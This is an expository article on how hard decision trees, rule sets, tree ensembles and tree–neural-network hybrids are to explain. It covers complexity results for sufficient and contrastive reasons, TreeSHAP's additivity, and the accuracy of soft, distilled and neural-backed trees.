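| Data set | Near-optimal trees | Without pointless last splits | With distinct predictions |
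|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (rearrest after prison) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon (accepting an offer) | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast tumours) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

Only about one in six trees on COMPAS, and one in twelve on Coupon, was a distinct model. Breiman observed that many trees fit the same data about equally well, and this is partly because the same model can be written as many different trees. But thousands of trees with different predictions remained on three of the four data sets, so most of his concern still applies.

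The layout of a tree can mislead readers who take it as information about the world. A common way to score a feature's importance is to add up how much its splits separate the classes. In the tree for "x1 and x2" with evenly distributed features, the feature tested second scores twice as high as the one tested first. Swapping the order swaps the scores, although the two features play the same role in the model.

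The layout also matters when data are missing. If x1 is unknown and x2 is no, a person following the tree that starts with x1 gets stuck, while the other tree gives the answer no at once. McTavish and colleagues avoid both problems by rewriting the tree as a short list of sufficient conditions. For the loan tree, the conditions for "will repay" are:

- many late payments and high savings
- few late payments and a high income
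- few late payments and a guarantor

The last condition no longer includes the redundant income test. When each feature value was missing half the time, trees of depth three could classify 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases using their rewritten form as by following paths, without guessing the missing values.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev object to rewriting the tree. Finding the shortest such list is, for logical formulas in general, hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and they show that the procedure McTavish and colleagues use needs exponential time and memory on some trees. They also prove that rewriting is unnecessary for handling missing values, finding minimal reasons and detecting equivalent trees, because a program can do all three in polynomial time by working on the trees directly. It can test equivalence, for example, by taking every pair of leaves with different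 predictions, one from each tree, and checking whether any input could reach both. On trees built to trigger the worst case, their algorithms were orders of magnitude faster than rewriting. McTavish and colleagues had argued that their simplification is efficient for trees with few leaves, and the trees in the table above have at most eight, so the objection doesn't cast doubt on the measurements there. The faster algorithms also don't produce the short list, which a reader may want for its own sake.

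### Reasons that hold most of the time

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the other features, even combinations that rarely occur, so an explanation may have to include features that almost never matter. A natural remedy is to require only that the prediction stays the same with some probability, say 95%, when the other features vary at random.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues proved in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) that this more relaxed kind of explanation is harder to find. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest probabilistic reason for a tree, whatever the required probability. If the user can choose the probability, no such algorithm finds a minimal one either, although one exists for the strict case.

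One of their examples shows why dropping features one at a time can fail. The tree predicts yes unless exactly two of its three features are yes, and the input has three yes values. With all three features fixed, the prediction is certain. Freeing any one or two of them lowers the probability of a yes to 50%, but freeing all three raises it to 62.5%, because only three of the eight possible inputs have exactly two yes values. A user who asks for a probability of at least 62.5% therefore needs no features in the explanation, but a program that drops one at a time would stop immediately and report all three. In the strict case this can't happen, because freeing more features never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one.

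The difficulty does not arise for some kinds of tree. Arenas and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding minimal reasons in monotone trees, where changing a feature from no to yes never changes the prediction from yes to no. They give another for trees in which any branch shares only a few features with the rest of the tree, and this algorithm finds both minimal and smallest reasons.

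### Rule sets and rule lists

The list of conditions for the loan tree is a decision set, a model that makes one prediction if any of its rules applies and the other if none does. In a decision list, the rules have an order, and the first one that applies determines the prediction. Both look simpler than a tree because each rule is short and can be read separately.

Decision sets and decision lists are computationally harder to explain than decision trees. The 2025 version of *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* shows that, for a single decision set or list, finding even a minimal sufficient reason is coNP-hard and finding a minimal contrastive reason is NP-hard. For a single tree, both problems are in P. They remain hard for sets and lists even if every rule has at most some fixed number of conditions.

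In the loan example, high savings and a high income together guarantee "will repay", but none of the three rules mentions that combination. To confirm it, we have to notice that the first rule covers everyone with many late payments and the second covers everyone with few. This is easy with three rules, but with hundreds of overlapping rules, deciding whether they jointly cover every remaining case is a coNP-complete problem. The paths in a tree never overlap, so a program can check them one by one. Lists have a further complication, because each rule applies only if all the earlier ones fail.

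Rule sets can be more compact than decision trees. Any tree can be converted into a rule set that is no larger, with one rule for each leaf of the chosen class, but the reverse conversion can make the model much larger. A shorter model can therefore leave more for the reader to work out. The explanation problems become manageable when there are only a few rules, because the exponential part of the running time depends only on the number of rules.

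These hardness results concern arbitrary rule sets, so they don't count against McTavish and colleagues, who turn trees into rules to make them easier to explain. If a program has listed all the minimal sufficient reasons of a small tree, it can check whether a set of features is sufficient by looking for a listed reason contained in that set. For the loan tree, the full list adds two conditions to the three above: high savings with a high income, and high savings with a guarantor.

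### Worst cases and ordinary readers

Finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete, but a hardness proof is about the worst inputs as models grow without limit, and the models people want to read are small. For a tree of depth four, a smallest sufficient reason has at most four features, because the features on the path are already sufficient. With 20 features to choose from, there are 6,196 sets of at most four, and a computer can check them all very quickly, so the hardness has no practical consequence for a tree of this size.

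Larger cases can also be manageable. Arenas and colleagues report that SAT solvers, programs that search for values that make a logical formula true, could find smallest and minimal probabilistic reasons in practical instances. For linear models, Barceló and colleagues show that counting completions takes polynomial time if the weights are small whole numbers, and that a program can approximate the count efficiently whatever the weights. The proofs still give reason to expect that some large models will be too hard for every solver, but they don't establish how often such models occur.

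The easy results need just as much caution, because "polynomial time" means polynomial in the size of the tree, so a large tree counts as no less interpretable than a small one. The tree with 705,432 leaves that reproduces a vote of 21 features belongs to the same class as the five-leaf loan tree, and a computer can answer four of the five questions about it efficiently. Computational interpretability compares kinds of model and doesn't measure whether a particular tree is too big to read.

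Barceló and colleagues describe their work as a study of how far a formal notion of interpretability agrees with common opinion about the subjective one, and they don't claim that theirs is the right notion. A person who receives a sufficient reason from a program has an explanation of one decision but may never have seen the tree. In Lipton's terms this is post-hoc explanation, and a fast algorithm for finding such reasons doesn't show that anyone could simulate the model.

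## Proofs about explaining an ensemble

Most questions about a single tree have fast algorithms because every input ends in one leaf. In an ensemble, every input ends in one leaf of each tree, and the prediction depends on the combination of those leaves. Bassan and colleagues worked out how much harder this makes the same five questions. The ensembles they studied use a majority vote, as random forests do, or a weighted vote, as boosted trees do. The results also hold if the trees output probabilities and the ensemble averages them.

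| Question | One tree | Ensemble of trees | One linear model | Ensemble of linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | P | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| Find a smallest change that flips the prediction | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Find a smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | second level | P | second level |
| Count the completions that keep the prediction | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
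| Compute Shapley values (independent features) | P | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

"Second level" means complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Researchers believe that all five questions are harder to answer for an ensemble of trees than for one tree. For linear models, this gap appears only in the first three rows, because counting and Shapley values are already hard for a single linear model. If the weights are small whole numbers, both become easy for a single linear model but stay hard for an ensemble.

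The 2024 version of *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* already contained the results in the first two rows for majority votes of trees, and Bassan and colleagues extended them to weighted votes and linear models. For the smallest sufficient reason, they report a gap in another group's earlier proof, which added a feature for each part of a logical formula and assumed that a smallest reason would contain only the added features. A reason can include the original features too. Bassan and colleagues offer a longer replacement proof, so this row depends on a newer argument than the others.

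### How a vote can encode a hard problem

The hardness comes from what a majority vote can express, as the three conditions for "will repay" in the loan example show. For each condition, we build one small tree that votes yes if the applicant meets it and no otherwise. Then we add two trees that always vote yes. An applicant who meets at least one condition gets at least three of the five votes, and an applicant who meets none gets only two, so the ensemble makes the same predictions as the rule set.

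This works for any number n of rules if we add n − 1 trees that always vote yes. Checking a sufficient reason for an ensemble is therefore at least as hard as checking one for a rule set, which is coNP-complete.

If the added trees always vote no instead, the ensemble predicts yes only when all the original trees vote yes. Suppose a museum wants to post guards at corridor junctions so that each corridor has a guard at one or both ends. Each junction is a feature (guard or no guard), and each corridor gets a two-test tree that votes yes if either end has a guard. With 100 corridors and 99 added trees that always vote no, the ensemble predicts yes only if every corridor has a guard.

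For a museum without guards, the ensemble predicts no. The smallest change that flips this to yes is adding the smallest set of guards that covers every corridor, and finding that set is an NP-complete problem called vertex cover. None of the trees is hard to read, and a patient person could work out the vote for any one placement of guards by hand, but searching through the possible placements is hard.

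### Ensembles of very small trees

The museum's trees have only three leaves each, so making the trees small doesn't make the ensemble easy to explain. Bassan and colleagues prove that all five questions they study remain hard for ensembles of trees, linear models or neural networks, even if every base model has at most some constant size and only the number of models grows. They conclude that ensembles are hard to explain because of the vote, not the size of the models.

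The constant depends on the question. For checking a sufficient reason, their appendix uses rules with three conditions, which correspond to trees with three tests and four leaves. For the smallest change, it uses two features per tree, as in the museum example. For the smallest sufficient reason, it relies on an earlier result about rules of constant length and gives no number. It also gives no number for counting, but two tests per tree are enough, because counting the guard placements that cover every corridor is a standard #P-complete problem.

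The proof about sufficient reasons needs trees with three tests, but checking a sufficient reason is also hard when the trees have at most two. Finding an input that meets as many requirements of the form "A or B" as possible is NP-hard, and a majority vote can encode this problem with trees of two tests and some trees that always vote the same way.

Ensembles are easier to explain when each tree has a single test, because the votes reduce to points per feature. To check a sufficient reason, a program sets every feature outside the reason to the value that is worst for the current prediction, then checks whether the prediction changes. To find the smallest change that alters the prediction, it first flips the features that move the most votes. A similar method finds a smallest sufficient reason. If all votes count equally, even counting completions takes polynomial time, because there are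 few possible totals. With arbitrary weights, counting can be as hard as it is for a linear model. The hardness of ensembles with small trees therefore doesn't extend to boosted one-test trees, except for counting and Shapley values when the weights are arbitrary.

Limiting the size of an explanation makes contrastive reasons easier to find, even when the ensemble is large. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* points out that a program can try changing every set of features up to a given size until the prediction changes. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are 166,750 ways to change between one and three of them, and a computer can run a forest on that many inputs quickly. This doesn't work for sufficient reasons, because confirming that three features are sufficient means ruling out a counterexample among the $2^{97}$ combinations of the other features. The problem remains coNP-hard even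 when the size of the reason is fixed.

### What changes when there are few trees

A random forest may have hundreds of trees, and the proofs above let the number grow without limit. To find out whether a small number helps, Bassan and colleagues use parameterized complexity, which separates one quantity, called the parameter, from the overall size of the problem. A problem can respond to a small parameter in several ways:

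- It is *fixed-parameter tractable* if the running time is some function of the parameter k multiplied by a fixed power of the problem's size. Vertex cover is an example, with k as the number of guards. The program picks an uncovered corridor, one of whose two ends must get a guard, and tries both. It repeats this until it runs out of guards, so there are at most $2^k$ branches. For ten guards that is 1,024 branches, however large the museum.
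- It is in *XP* if the running time is polynomial for every fixed k, but the power may grow with k. An example is finding k people in a crowd who all know each other, which is called the clique problem. In a crowd of 1,000 there are about 166 million groups of three to try, but $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ groups of ten. Researchers believe that this problem isn't fixed-parameter tractable.
- It is *para-NP-hard* if it remains NP-hard for some fixed k. An example is colouring the nodes of a network so that no two neighbours have the same colour. This is NP-complete with only three colours, so keeping the number of colours small doesn't help.

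With the number of base models as the parameter, trees and linear models behave very differently:

| Question | Ensemble of k trees | Ensemble of k linear models |
|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial for any fixed k | coNP-complete from k = 2 |
| Find a smallest change | polynomial for any fixed k | NP-complete from k = 2 |
| Find a smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard from k = 1 | second level from k = 5 |
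| Count completions | polynomial for any fixed k | #P-complete from k = 1 |
| Compute Shapley values | polynomial for any fixed k | #P-hard from k = 1 |

For a fixed number of trees, four of the five questions take polynomial time, because a program can merge the trees into one and apply the fast methods for single trees. For example, three trees with 50 leaves each have at most 125,000 combinations of leaves, so the merged tree has at most that many leaves.

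Ten trees of the same size have about $10^{17}$ combinations, which is too many to list. This growth is probably unavoidable. Two leaves are compatible unless their paths require different values for the same feature. If every two leaves in a combination are compatible, some input reaches all of them. So a counterexample to a proposed sufficient reason is a set of k mutually compatible leaves, one from each tree, that agree with the fixed features and whose votes produce the other prediction. Finding such a set is the clique problem with leaves in place of people. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* shows that the question is also at least as hard as clique, so it probably has no fixed-parameter algorithm when the trees can be of any size. For an ensemble of 100 trees, a running time that is polynomial for any fixed k can have an exponent of 100.

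Limiting both the number of trees and the size of each tree removes this problem. If each of the k trees has at most m leaves, there are at most $m^k$ combinations of leaves, and for a constant m this bound depends only on k. The ensemble also tests at most k(m − 1) different features, so a program can find even a smallest sufficient reason by trying every subset of those features.

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* proves a stronger result, which limits only the number of leaves for whichever class has fewer. A tree that predicts yes only if a hundred features are all yes has 101 leaves, but only one is a yes-leaf, so it counts as small here. The result also covers global explanations, such as a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction "will repay" for everyone who has them.

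Finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for one tree, so it is still hard for an ensemble of a few large trees, though more manageable than for an ensemble of many. Bassan and colleagues first list all the minimal contrastive reasons, which takes polynomial time when the number of trees is fixed. They then look for the smallest set of features that overlaps with every contrastive reason.

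The applicant with few late payments, a high income, high savings and no guarantor shows why this works. The prediction flips if her income changes, or if her late payments and savings both change, and these are the only minimal contrastive reasons. A sufficient reason must include a feature from each, so it must contain income and at least one of late payments and savings. The smallest sufficient reasons are therefore the same two as before, income with late payments and income with savings. The second step is still NP-hard in general, but a SAT solver can often solve it.

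### Why two linear tests are hard to combine

An ensemble of just two linear models is enough to make all five questions hard. The reason is subset sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact target. For example, no selection from 14, 23, 31, 47 and 52 adds up to 100. The nearest totals are 99 (47 + 52) and 101 (23 + 31 + 47). Five numbers allow only 32 selections, but 60 numbers allow more than $10^{18}$.

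We can put the puzzle into an oblique tree. Let each feature in x record whether we select one of the numbers, and let the weights w be the numbers themselves, so that w·x is the total of the selection:

- Is w·x ≥ 100?
  - Yes: is w·x ≤ 100?
    - Yes: predict yes
    - No: predict no
  - No: predict no

An input reaches the yes-leaf only if w·x = 100. No input does with the five numbers above, so the tree always predicts no, and the empty set of features is a sufficient reason for every prediction. But a program has to solve the puzzle to confirm this. Checking a sufficient reason is therefore coNP-complete for oblique trees, even those with only three leaves.

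In an ordinary tree, a program can tell whether any input reaches a leaf by checking the path to that leaf for contradictory answers. The fast algorithms for single trees depend on this check, so they don't work on oblique trees. Oblique tests create a computational problem as soon as a path combines two of them, in addition to the difficulty for readers that Upadhya and Cohen point out.

Bassan and colleagues use the same idea for an ensemble of two linear models. One model votes yes if the total is at most 99.5, and the other if it is at least 100.5. Since the numbers are whole, a total of 100 gets no yes votes, and every other total gets one yes and one no. Their definition counts a tie as a yes, so the ensemble predicts yes for every input exactly when no selection adds up to 100. The proof doesn't depend on this rule, because adding a third model that always votes yes would produce the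 same predictions without any ties.

Each of the two models is easy to explain on its own. For a single linear model, a program can check a sufficient reason by giving every free feature its worst value. With two models, the worst value for one may be the best for the other, so the program has to find a single set of values that changes both predictions.

Finding the smallest change is also hard for two models, and the proof uses a variant of subset sum that fixes how many numbers to select. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard for two models too, because checking whether it has size zero means checking whether the empty set is sufficient. The "five" in the table is the number of models for which Bassan and colleagues prove the stronger result that this problem is as hard as any in the second level. They add that any mixed ensemble is hard to explain if it can include even two linear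 models alongside its trees.

Two assumptions limit what this result means for real models. One is that the weights can have many digits. With small whole numbers, a program can solve subset sum by keeping a table of the totals it can reach. For the five numbers above, the table has at most 168 entries, from 0 to 167. With a similar table of pairs of totals, a program can check a sufficient reason for two linear models with small weights in polynomial time. For ensembles with many linear models, counting and computing Shapley values remain #P-hard even when the weights are small.

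The other assumption is that each model turns its weighted sum into a yes or no before the vote. If the ensemble adds up the weighted sums instead, the result is a linear model, and the questions are no harder than for any single linear model.

A vote among linear models is a small neural network in which each model is a hidden unit, which helps to explain why it is so much harder to analyse than a single linear model. By contrast, Bassan and colleagues prove that explaining an ensemble of neural networks is in no harder a complexity class than explaining a single network, for any question whose class doesn't change under polynomial-time translation. A program can place the networks side by side and add a final layer that takes the vote, and the combined network is not much larger than its parts together. Trees can't always be merged this compactly, since merging 21 one-test trees into one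 tree can take 705,432 leaves. All five questions are already hard for a single network, so this result is no reason to prefer networks.

### Why TreeSHAP is fast

The table lists Shapley values as #P-hard to compute for tree ensembles, yet data scientists routinely compute them for boosted ensembles with hundreds of trees. They use TreeSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018. Its running time grows in proportion to the product of the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth. For 500 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of six, that product is about 1.2 million, which a computer can handle quickly.

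Computing Shapley values from the definition requires the average prediction for every set of known features, and the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of features. TreeSHAP avoids listing the sets. In a single tree, the average prediction is the sum of the leaf values, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that leaf. Only the features on the path to a leaf affect this probability. The weights in the Shapley formula depend only on how many features are known, so TreeSHAP can group the sets by size as it moves down the path.

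The step from one tree to many is simple because Shapley values are additive. The formula only adds and subtracts average predictions, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. For an ensemble that predicts the weighted sum F of its trees, the Shapley value of feature i is therefore

$$\phi_i(F) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_b\,\phi_i(T_b)$$

so a program can explain each tree separately and add up the results. This works for an ensemble that predicts a number, such as a house price. It also works for a boosted classifier if the user wants to explain the total score before the classifier compares it with a threshold, which is what TreeSHAP normally explains.

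Additivity fails once the output is the yes-or-no decision. Suppose a bank gives an applicant 3 points for a high income, 1 for high savings and 1 for a guarantor, and approves the loan at 3 points or more. Each rule is a tree with one test. Savings and a guarantor together give only 2 points, so the decision depends on income alone. For an applicant who has all three, with every combination of features equally likely, the Shapley values are:

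| Feature | For the score | For the decision |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| High savings | 0.5 | 0 |
| Guarantor | 0.5 | 0 |

The values for the score are correct, but they don't explain the decision. The bank would be wrong to tell the applicant that her savings helped her get the loan, even though they raised her score. Adding up the trees' separate Shapley values doesn't give the values for the decision, because a feature's effect depends on whether the other trees have already brought the total close to the threshold.

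A property of Shapley values explains why the decision is hard in general. They always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. If all combinations of n yes-or-no features are equally likely, and a yes counts as 1, then for a decision f

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = f(x) - \frac{\text{number of inputs with the prediction yes}}{2^n}$$

Anyone who could compute the Shapley values of the decision quickly could therefore count the inputs that get a yes. For the museum ensemble, this means counting the guard placements that cover every corridor, which is #P-complete. For the score, the last term is instead the average score, which a program can compute by adding the averages of the trees.

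Bassan and colleagues support this distinction in their appendix, where they warn that results about Shapley values may differ between regression, where a model predicts a number, and classification. For example, computing the values is feasible for linear regression but may be intractable for linear classifiers. The #P-hard entry for tree ensembles concerns classification, so it doesn't conflict with TreeSHAP.

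The hardness results also concern exact values. A program can estimate the Shapley values of a decision by revealing the features in random orders, filling in the unknown ones at random, and averaging how much the prediction changes when each feature is revealed. It can also sample random completions to estimate the share that keep a prediction. With 10,000 samples, the typical error is at most half a percentage point. Sampling is less useful for checking a sufficient reason, because it can miss a rare counterexample.

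### Few deep trees or many shallow ones

Bassan and colleagues draw a practical lesson from their results, that an ensemble of fewer but deeper trees is computationally preferable to one of many shallow trees. They distinguish computational interpretability from human understanding, and they didn't test the advice on readers. Two ensembles with 800 leaves each show how it works out for computers and for people, if the trees are balanced:

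| | 100 trees with 8 leaves | 2 trees with 400 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of leaves, at most | about $2 \times 10^{90}$ | 160,000 |
| Tests in the whole ensemble | 700 | 798 |
| Tests for one prediction | 300 | 16 to 18 |

A program that goes through combinations of leaves has vastly fewer to check with the two deep trees. A person checking one prediction is also better off with them, with at most 18 tests to follow instead of 300. But someone who wants to understand the whole model has slightly more tests to read in the deep trees, and each test may matter only in combination with seven or eight others on the same path. In the shallow trees, no path combines more than three features.

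The advice can be wrong for both people and computers when each tree has only one test. A thousand such trees on ten features still reduce to ten graphs. They have $2^{1000}$ leaf combinations, but a program can find sufficient reasons and smallest changes from the features' separate contributions without going through those combinations. Two trees with 400 leaves each usually have no such summary. The advice makes more sense for trees that combine several features, but even then the ensemble must have very few trees, since ten trees with 50 leaves each already have about $10^{17}$ combinations.

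A designer who follows it may also lose accuracy, since two trees leave little to average.

In practice, computers can still analyze some large ensembles. Bassan and colleagues cite several programs that translate questions about tree ensembles into logical formulas or integer programming problems and pass them to a general solver. As with single trees, the hardness proofs don't show how often an ensemble trained on real data will be too hard for such a program.

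## Trees that contain neural networks

A single tree can be as hard to explain as a large ensemble if it has a neural network inside it. Designers combine trees with neural networks to improve accuracy. Ordinary trees work well on loan applications, where a single feature such as income carries a lot of information, but poorly on photographs, where a single pixel carries almost none.

### Where the network sits

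Suppose the bank wants its tree to use each applicant's account history, a list of thousands of transactions. No simple threshold applies to such a list, so the bank trains a network to process it. The network could go in four places:

| Place | What a reader can still follow | What is opaque |
|---|---|---|
| In a test | The order of the tests and the answer to each | Why the network answered yes or no |
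| In a leaf | Who reaches that leaf, and every decision made at the other leaves | The decisions for applicants who reach it |
| Before the tree, turning transactions into scores that the tree tests | Which score passed which threshold | What the scores measure |
| As a gate that picks one of several trees | Everything inside the chosen tree | Why the gate picked that tree |

A neural network reduces a tree's interpretability least when it is in a leaf, because it affects only the cases that reach that leaf. If 95% of applicants end up in other leaves, the tree explains their decisions as well as before. A network that processes the inputs before they reach the tree can affect every decision.

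Gates come from mixture-of-experts models, in which a network called the gate chooses among smaller models called experts. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) says that such gates usually choose several experts at once, often four or five, and blend their outputs. If the experts were trees, a reader would have to follow several of them and weight the results.

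Some designs put networks in more than one part of the tree. *A Survey of Techniques All Classifiers Can Learn from Deep Networks* (2019) describes the adaptive neural tree, which learns a new representation of the input at every test and along every branch. A test three levels down therefore uses features that have already been transformed several times.

Even a simple step before the trees can hide complexity. *Soft Gradient Boosting with Learnable Feature Transforms for Sequential Regression* (2025) multiplies the input by a learned matrix before passing it to the trees. Each new feature is a weighted sum of the original ones, so a test on one new feature looks like an ordinary threshold but is an oblique test on the original features.

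### Soft trees

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes all parameters in small steps that reduce the error. This doesn't work for an ordinary tree, because a tiny change to a threshold usually sends every training case the same way as before. A soft tree solves the problem by sending each input both ways, with probabilities that change smoothly. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, give the probability of going right at test i as

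$$p_i(x) = \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $w_i$ holds one weight per feature and $b_i$ is a constant. The probability of going left is $1 - p_i(x)$. Each test has the form of a single unit in a neural network. The probability of reaching a leaf ℓ is the product of the probabilities along its path:

$$\mu_\ell(x) = \prod_{i:\ \ell \text{ lies right of } i} p_i(x) \prod_{i:\ \ell \text{ lies left of } i} \bigl(1 - p_i(x)\bigr)$$

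The tree's prediction is then the sum over all leaves,

$$F(x) = \sum_{\ell} \mu_\ell(x)\, Q_\ell$$

where $Q_\ell$ is the fixed prediction at leaf ℓ, for example a probability of repayment.

A soft tree of depth three on eight features has seven tests, each with eight weights and a constant, which makes 63 routing parameters. Since σ never reaches exactly 0 or 1, all eight leaves contribute to every prediction. A hard tree of the same shape that tests one feature at a time is much easier to work through:

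| | Hard tree | Soft tree |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that determine the routing | 14 (7 features, 7 thresholds) | 63 |
| Tests used for one prediction | 3 | 7 |
| Features used for one prediction | at most 3 | 8 |
| Leaves that contribute | 1 | 8 |
| Work for one prediction | 3 comparisons | 76 multiplications, 7 values of σ, and the additions |

The extra leaves matter more when the tests are less decisive. If every test on the most likely path is 99% certain, the leaf at its end gets 97% of the weight. At 90% certainty it gets 73%, and at 60% it gets only 22%, so the other seven leaves, with a combined 78%, can easily change the prediction.

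Frosst and Hinton multiply the weighted sums by a constant to make the tests more decisive, and they use only the most probable leaf for the prediction. Averaging over all leaves was marginally more accurate, but the explanation would then involve every test in the tree, and the number of tests grows exponentially with depth. With a single leaf, the explanation is the list of tests on its path, but that list doesn't always prove that the leaf was the most probable one. If the leaf's probability is above one half, no other leaf can be more probable. Otherwise, a reader has to calculate other paths too.

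Their main example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. A path of eight tests involves 6,272 weights, too many to read as numbers, but the weights of one test can be viewed as an image. In a smaller tree that they drew, one test only had to separate 3s from 8s, and its image showed the two areas where strokes would close a 3 into an 8. This method requires spatial data. Their Letter data set describes characters by numerical attributes, so the weights of a test don't form an image.

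To improve accuracy, Frosst and Hinton trained a network first and then trained the tree to imitate it, a procedure called distillation:

| Data set | Tree trained on the labels | Distilled tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect4 (outcome of a board game) | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letter | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks) |

Distillation closed about half of the accuracy gap between the soft tree and the neural network on MNIST, but only a sixth on Letter. Breiman's ordinary tree got 87.6% right on what is probably the same letter task, though that tree may have been much larger. Frosst and Hinton claimed that a reader can engage directly with each decision in a soft tree, but they didn't test this with readers.

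### Converting a soft tree into a hard one

Training a soft tree and converting it afterwards is one way to combine the convenience of gradient descent with a readable result. Silva, Killian and colleagues do this in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). At each test, they keep only the feature with the largest weight, divide the threshold by that weight so that it applies to the raw feature, and replace the smooth probability with a yes or no. At each leaf, they keep only the preferred action.

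An invented test for a spacecraft shows what can go wrong. Suppose the soft test goes right with probability

$$\sigma\bigl(10\,(0.6 \cdot \text{tilt} + 0.5 \cdot \text{speed} - 0.4)\bigr)$$

The converted test uses only tilt and goes right if tilt is above 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. With a tilt of 0.3 and a speed of 0.9, it goes left, although the soft test goes right with 91% probability. The results differ because the soft test depends almost as much on speed as on tilt, and the conversion removed speed.

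Accuracy can also drop when the conversion keeps all the features, because hard routing follows the more probable branch at each test and can miss the most probable leaf. Suppose the first test gives the left branch 55% probability and the next test on the left splits evenly, so each leaf there gets 27.5%. If the test on the right gives one branch 95%, the leaf on that branch gets about 43%, but a hard tree goes left at the first test and never reaches it.

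Silva and colleagues measured the effect on four control tasks, where a higher average return is better:

| Task | Soft tree | Converted tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 499.5 | 500 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 97.9 | −88 | 87.7 |
| Tracking wildfires with drones | −32.0 | −36.4 | −86.7 |
| Fighting units in StarCraft II | 6.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

The paper's claim that converted trees are competitive with the best networks holds for the cart and wildfire tasks but not for the spacecraft task, where the converted tree did far worse than both the network and the soft tree it came from. Converted trees still beat ordinary trees fitted to the best model's recorded actions on all four tasks. Fifteen participants also worked through a converted cart policy faster than through a simplified network.

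*Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) still uses this method, keeping the feature with the largest weight at each test. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) instead "freezes" the soft tree by making the tests hard but keeping their weighted sums. Freezing loses little when the soft tests are already very steep. But the result is an oblique tree, which is harder to read and can be computationally hard to explain even with three leaves, as the subset-sum example showed.

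Other researchers avoid conversion by training the hard tree itself. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) makes predictions with hard tests on single features and treats the tests as smooth only when calculating parameter updates. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) trains hard trees directly as policies. Panda and colleagues object that treating hard tests as smooth during training optimises a slightly different function from the one that makes the predictions.

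Their alternative is a network that makes exactly the same predictions as a hard oblique tree. For each test, the network computes the weighted sum minus the threshold, which is positive if the input goes right and negative if it goes left. It then scores each leaf by adding up the absolute values of these numbers, leaving out any test where the input goes the opposite way from the path to that leaf. Suppose the first test gives +3, and a second test on the right-hand branch gives −2. The leaf reached by going right and then left matches both results, so it scores 5. The leaf reached by going left at the first test scores 2, because the 3 is left out, and the leaf reached by going right twice scores 3, because the 2 is left out. The correct leaf always scores highest because the path to every other leaf contradicts at least one test result.

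For classification, gradient descent can train this network without approximation, and the tree can be read directly from the trained weights. Panda and colleagues report that their method was the most accurate of those they compared on every classification data set they tried. Their construction also shows that a model isn't opaque just because it is a neural network, since this network is as readable as the oblique tree it represents.

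### Trees on top of deep networks

For images, the most accurate combinations put a deep network before the tree. In *Deep Neural Decision Forests*, Kontschieder, Fiterau and colleagues (2015) replaced the final layer of an image network with a forest of soft trees and trained everything together. Each test applies σ to an output of the network. On MNIST, ten trees of depth five reduced the network's error from 0.9% to 0.7%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object, the correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses 10.02% of the time, and replacing the network's final layers with 30 trees reduced this to 7.84%.

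Kontschieder and colleagues also trained a soft forest of 80 trees, each of depth ten, directly on patches of the MNIST images, without a deep network. Its error was 2.8%. Full trees of these depths would give it 81,920 leaves, compared with 320 for the forest on top of the network. By leaf count, the more accurate model is 256 times simpler, but only because the count excludes the network, which does most of the computation.

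The ImageNet forests would be unreadable even if every network output had an obvious meaning. A full tree of depth 15 has 32,767 tests, so 30 such trees have almost a million, and each test combines 500 network outputs. Kontschieder and colleagues aimed for accuracy and didn't claim that people could read the result. In *End-to-End Learning of Decision Trees and Forests* (2019), Hehn, Kooij and Hamprecht criticise the design for giving up a main attraction of trees, that each input passes through only a few nodes.

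Training reduces this problem but does not remove it. After 1,000 passes through the data, most test outputs on ImageNet were close to 0 or 1, so an image reached only a small share of the leaves with noticeable probability. But uncertainty accumulates along a path. If each of the 15 tests gives one branch a probability of 99%, the most likely leaf gets only 86% of the weight.

A neural-backed decision tree is a single tree designed to be interpretable as well as accurate. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) starts from the final layer of a trained image network, which holds one list of weights per class. It builds the tree by repeatedly pairing the classes or groups whose weights are most similar, and gives each group the average weights of its classes. At each node, the model compares the image's features with each branch's weights and turns the results into probabilities. It predicts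 the class with the most probable path. Further training aims to increase the probability of the correct path.

| Data set | Original network | Tree with soft routing | Tree with hard routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (10 classes) | 97.62% | 97.55% | 97.55% |
| CIFAR100 (100 classes) | 82.09% | 82.97% | 82.21% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 67.65% | 67.72% | 64.39% |

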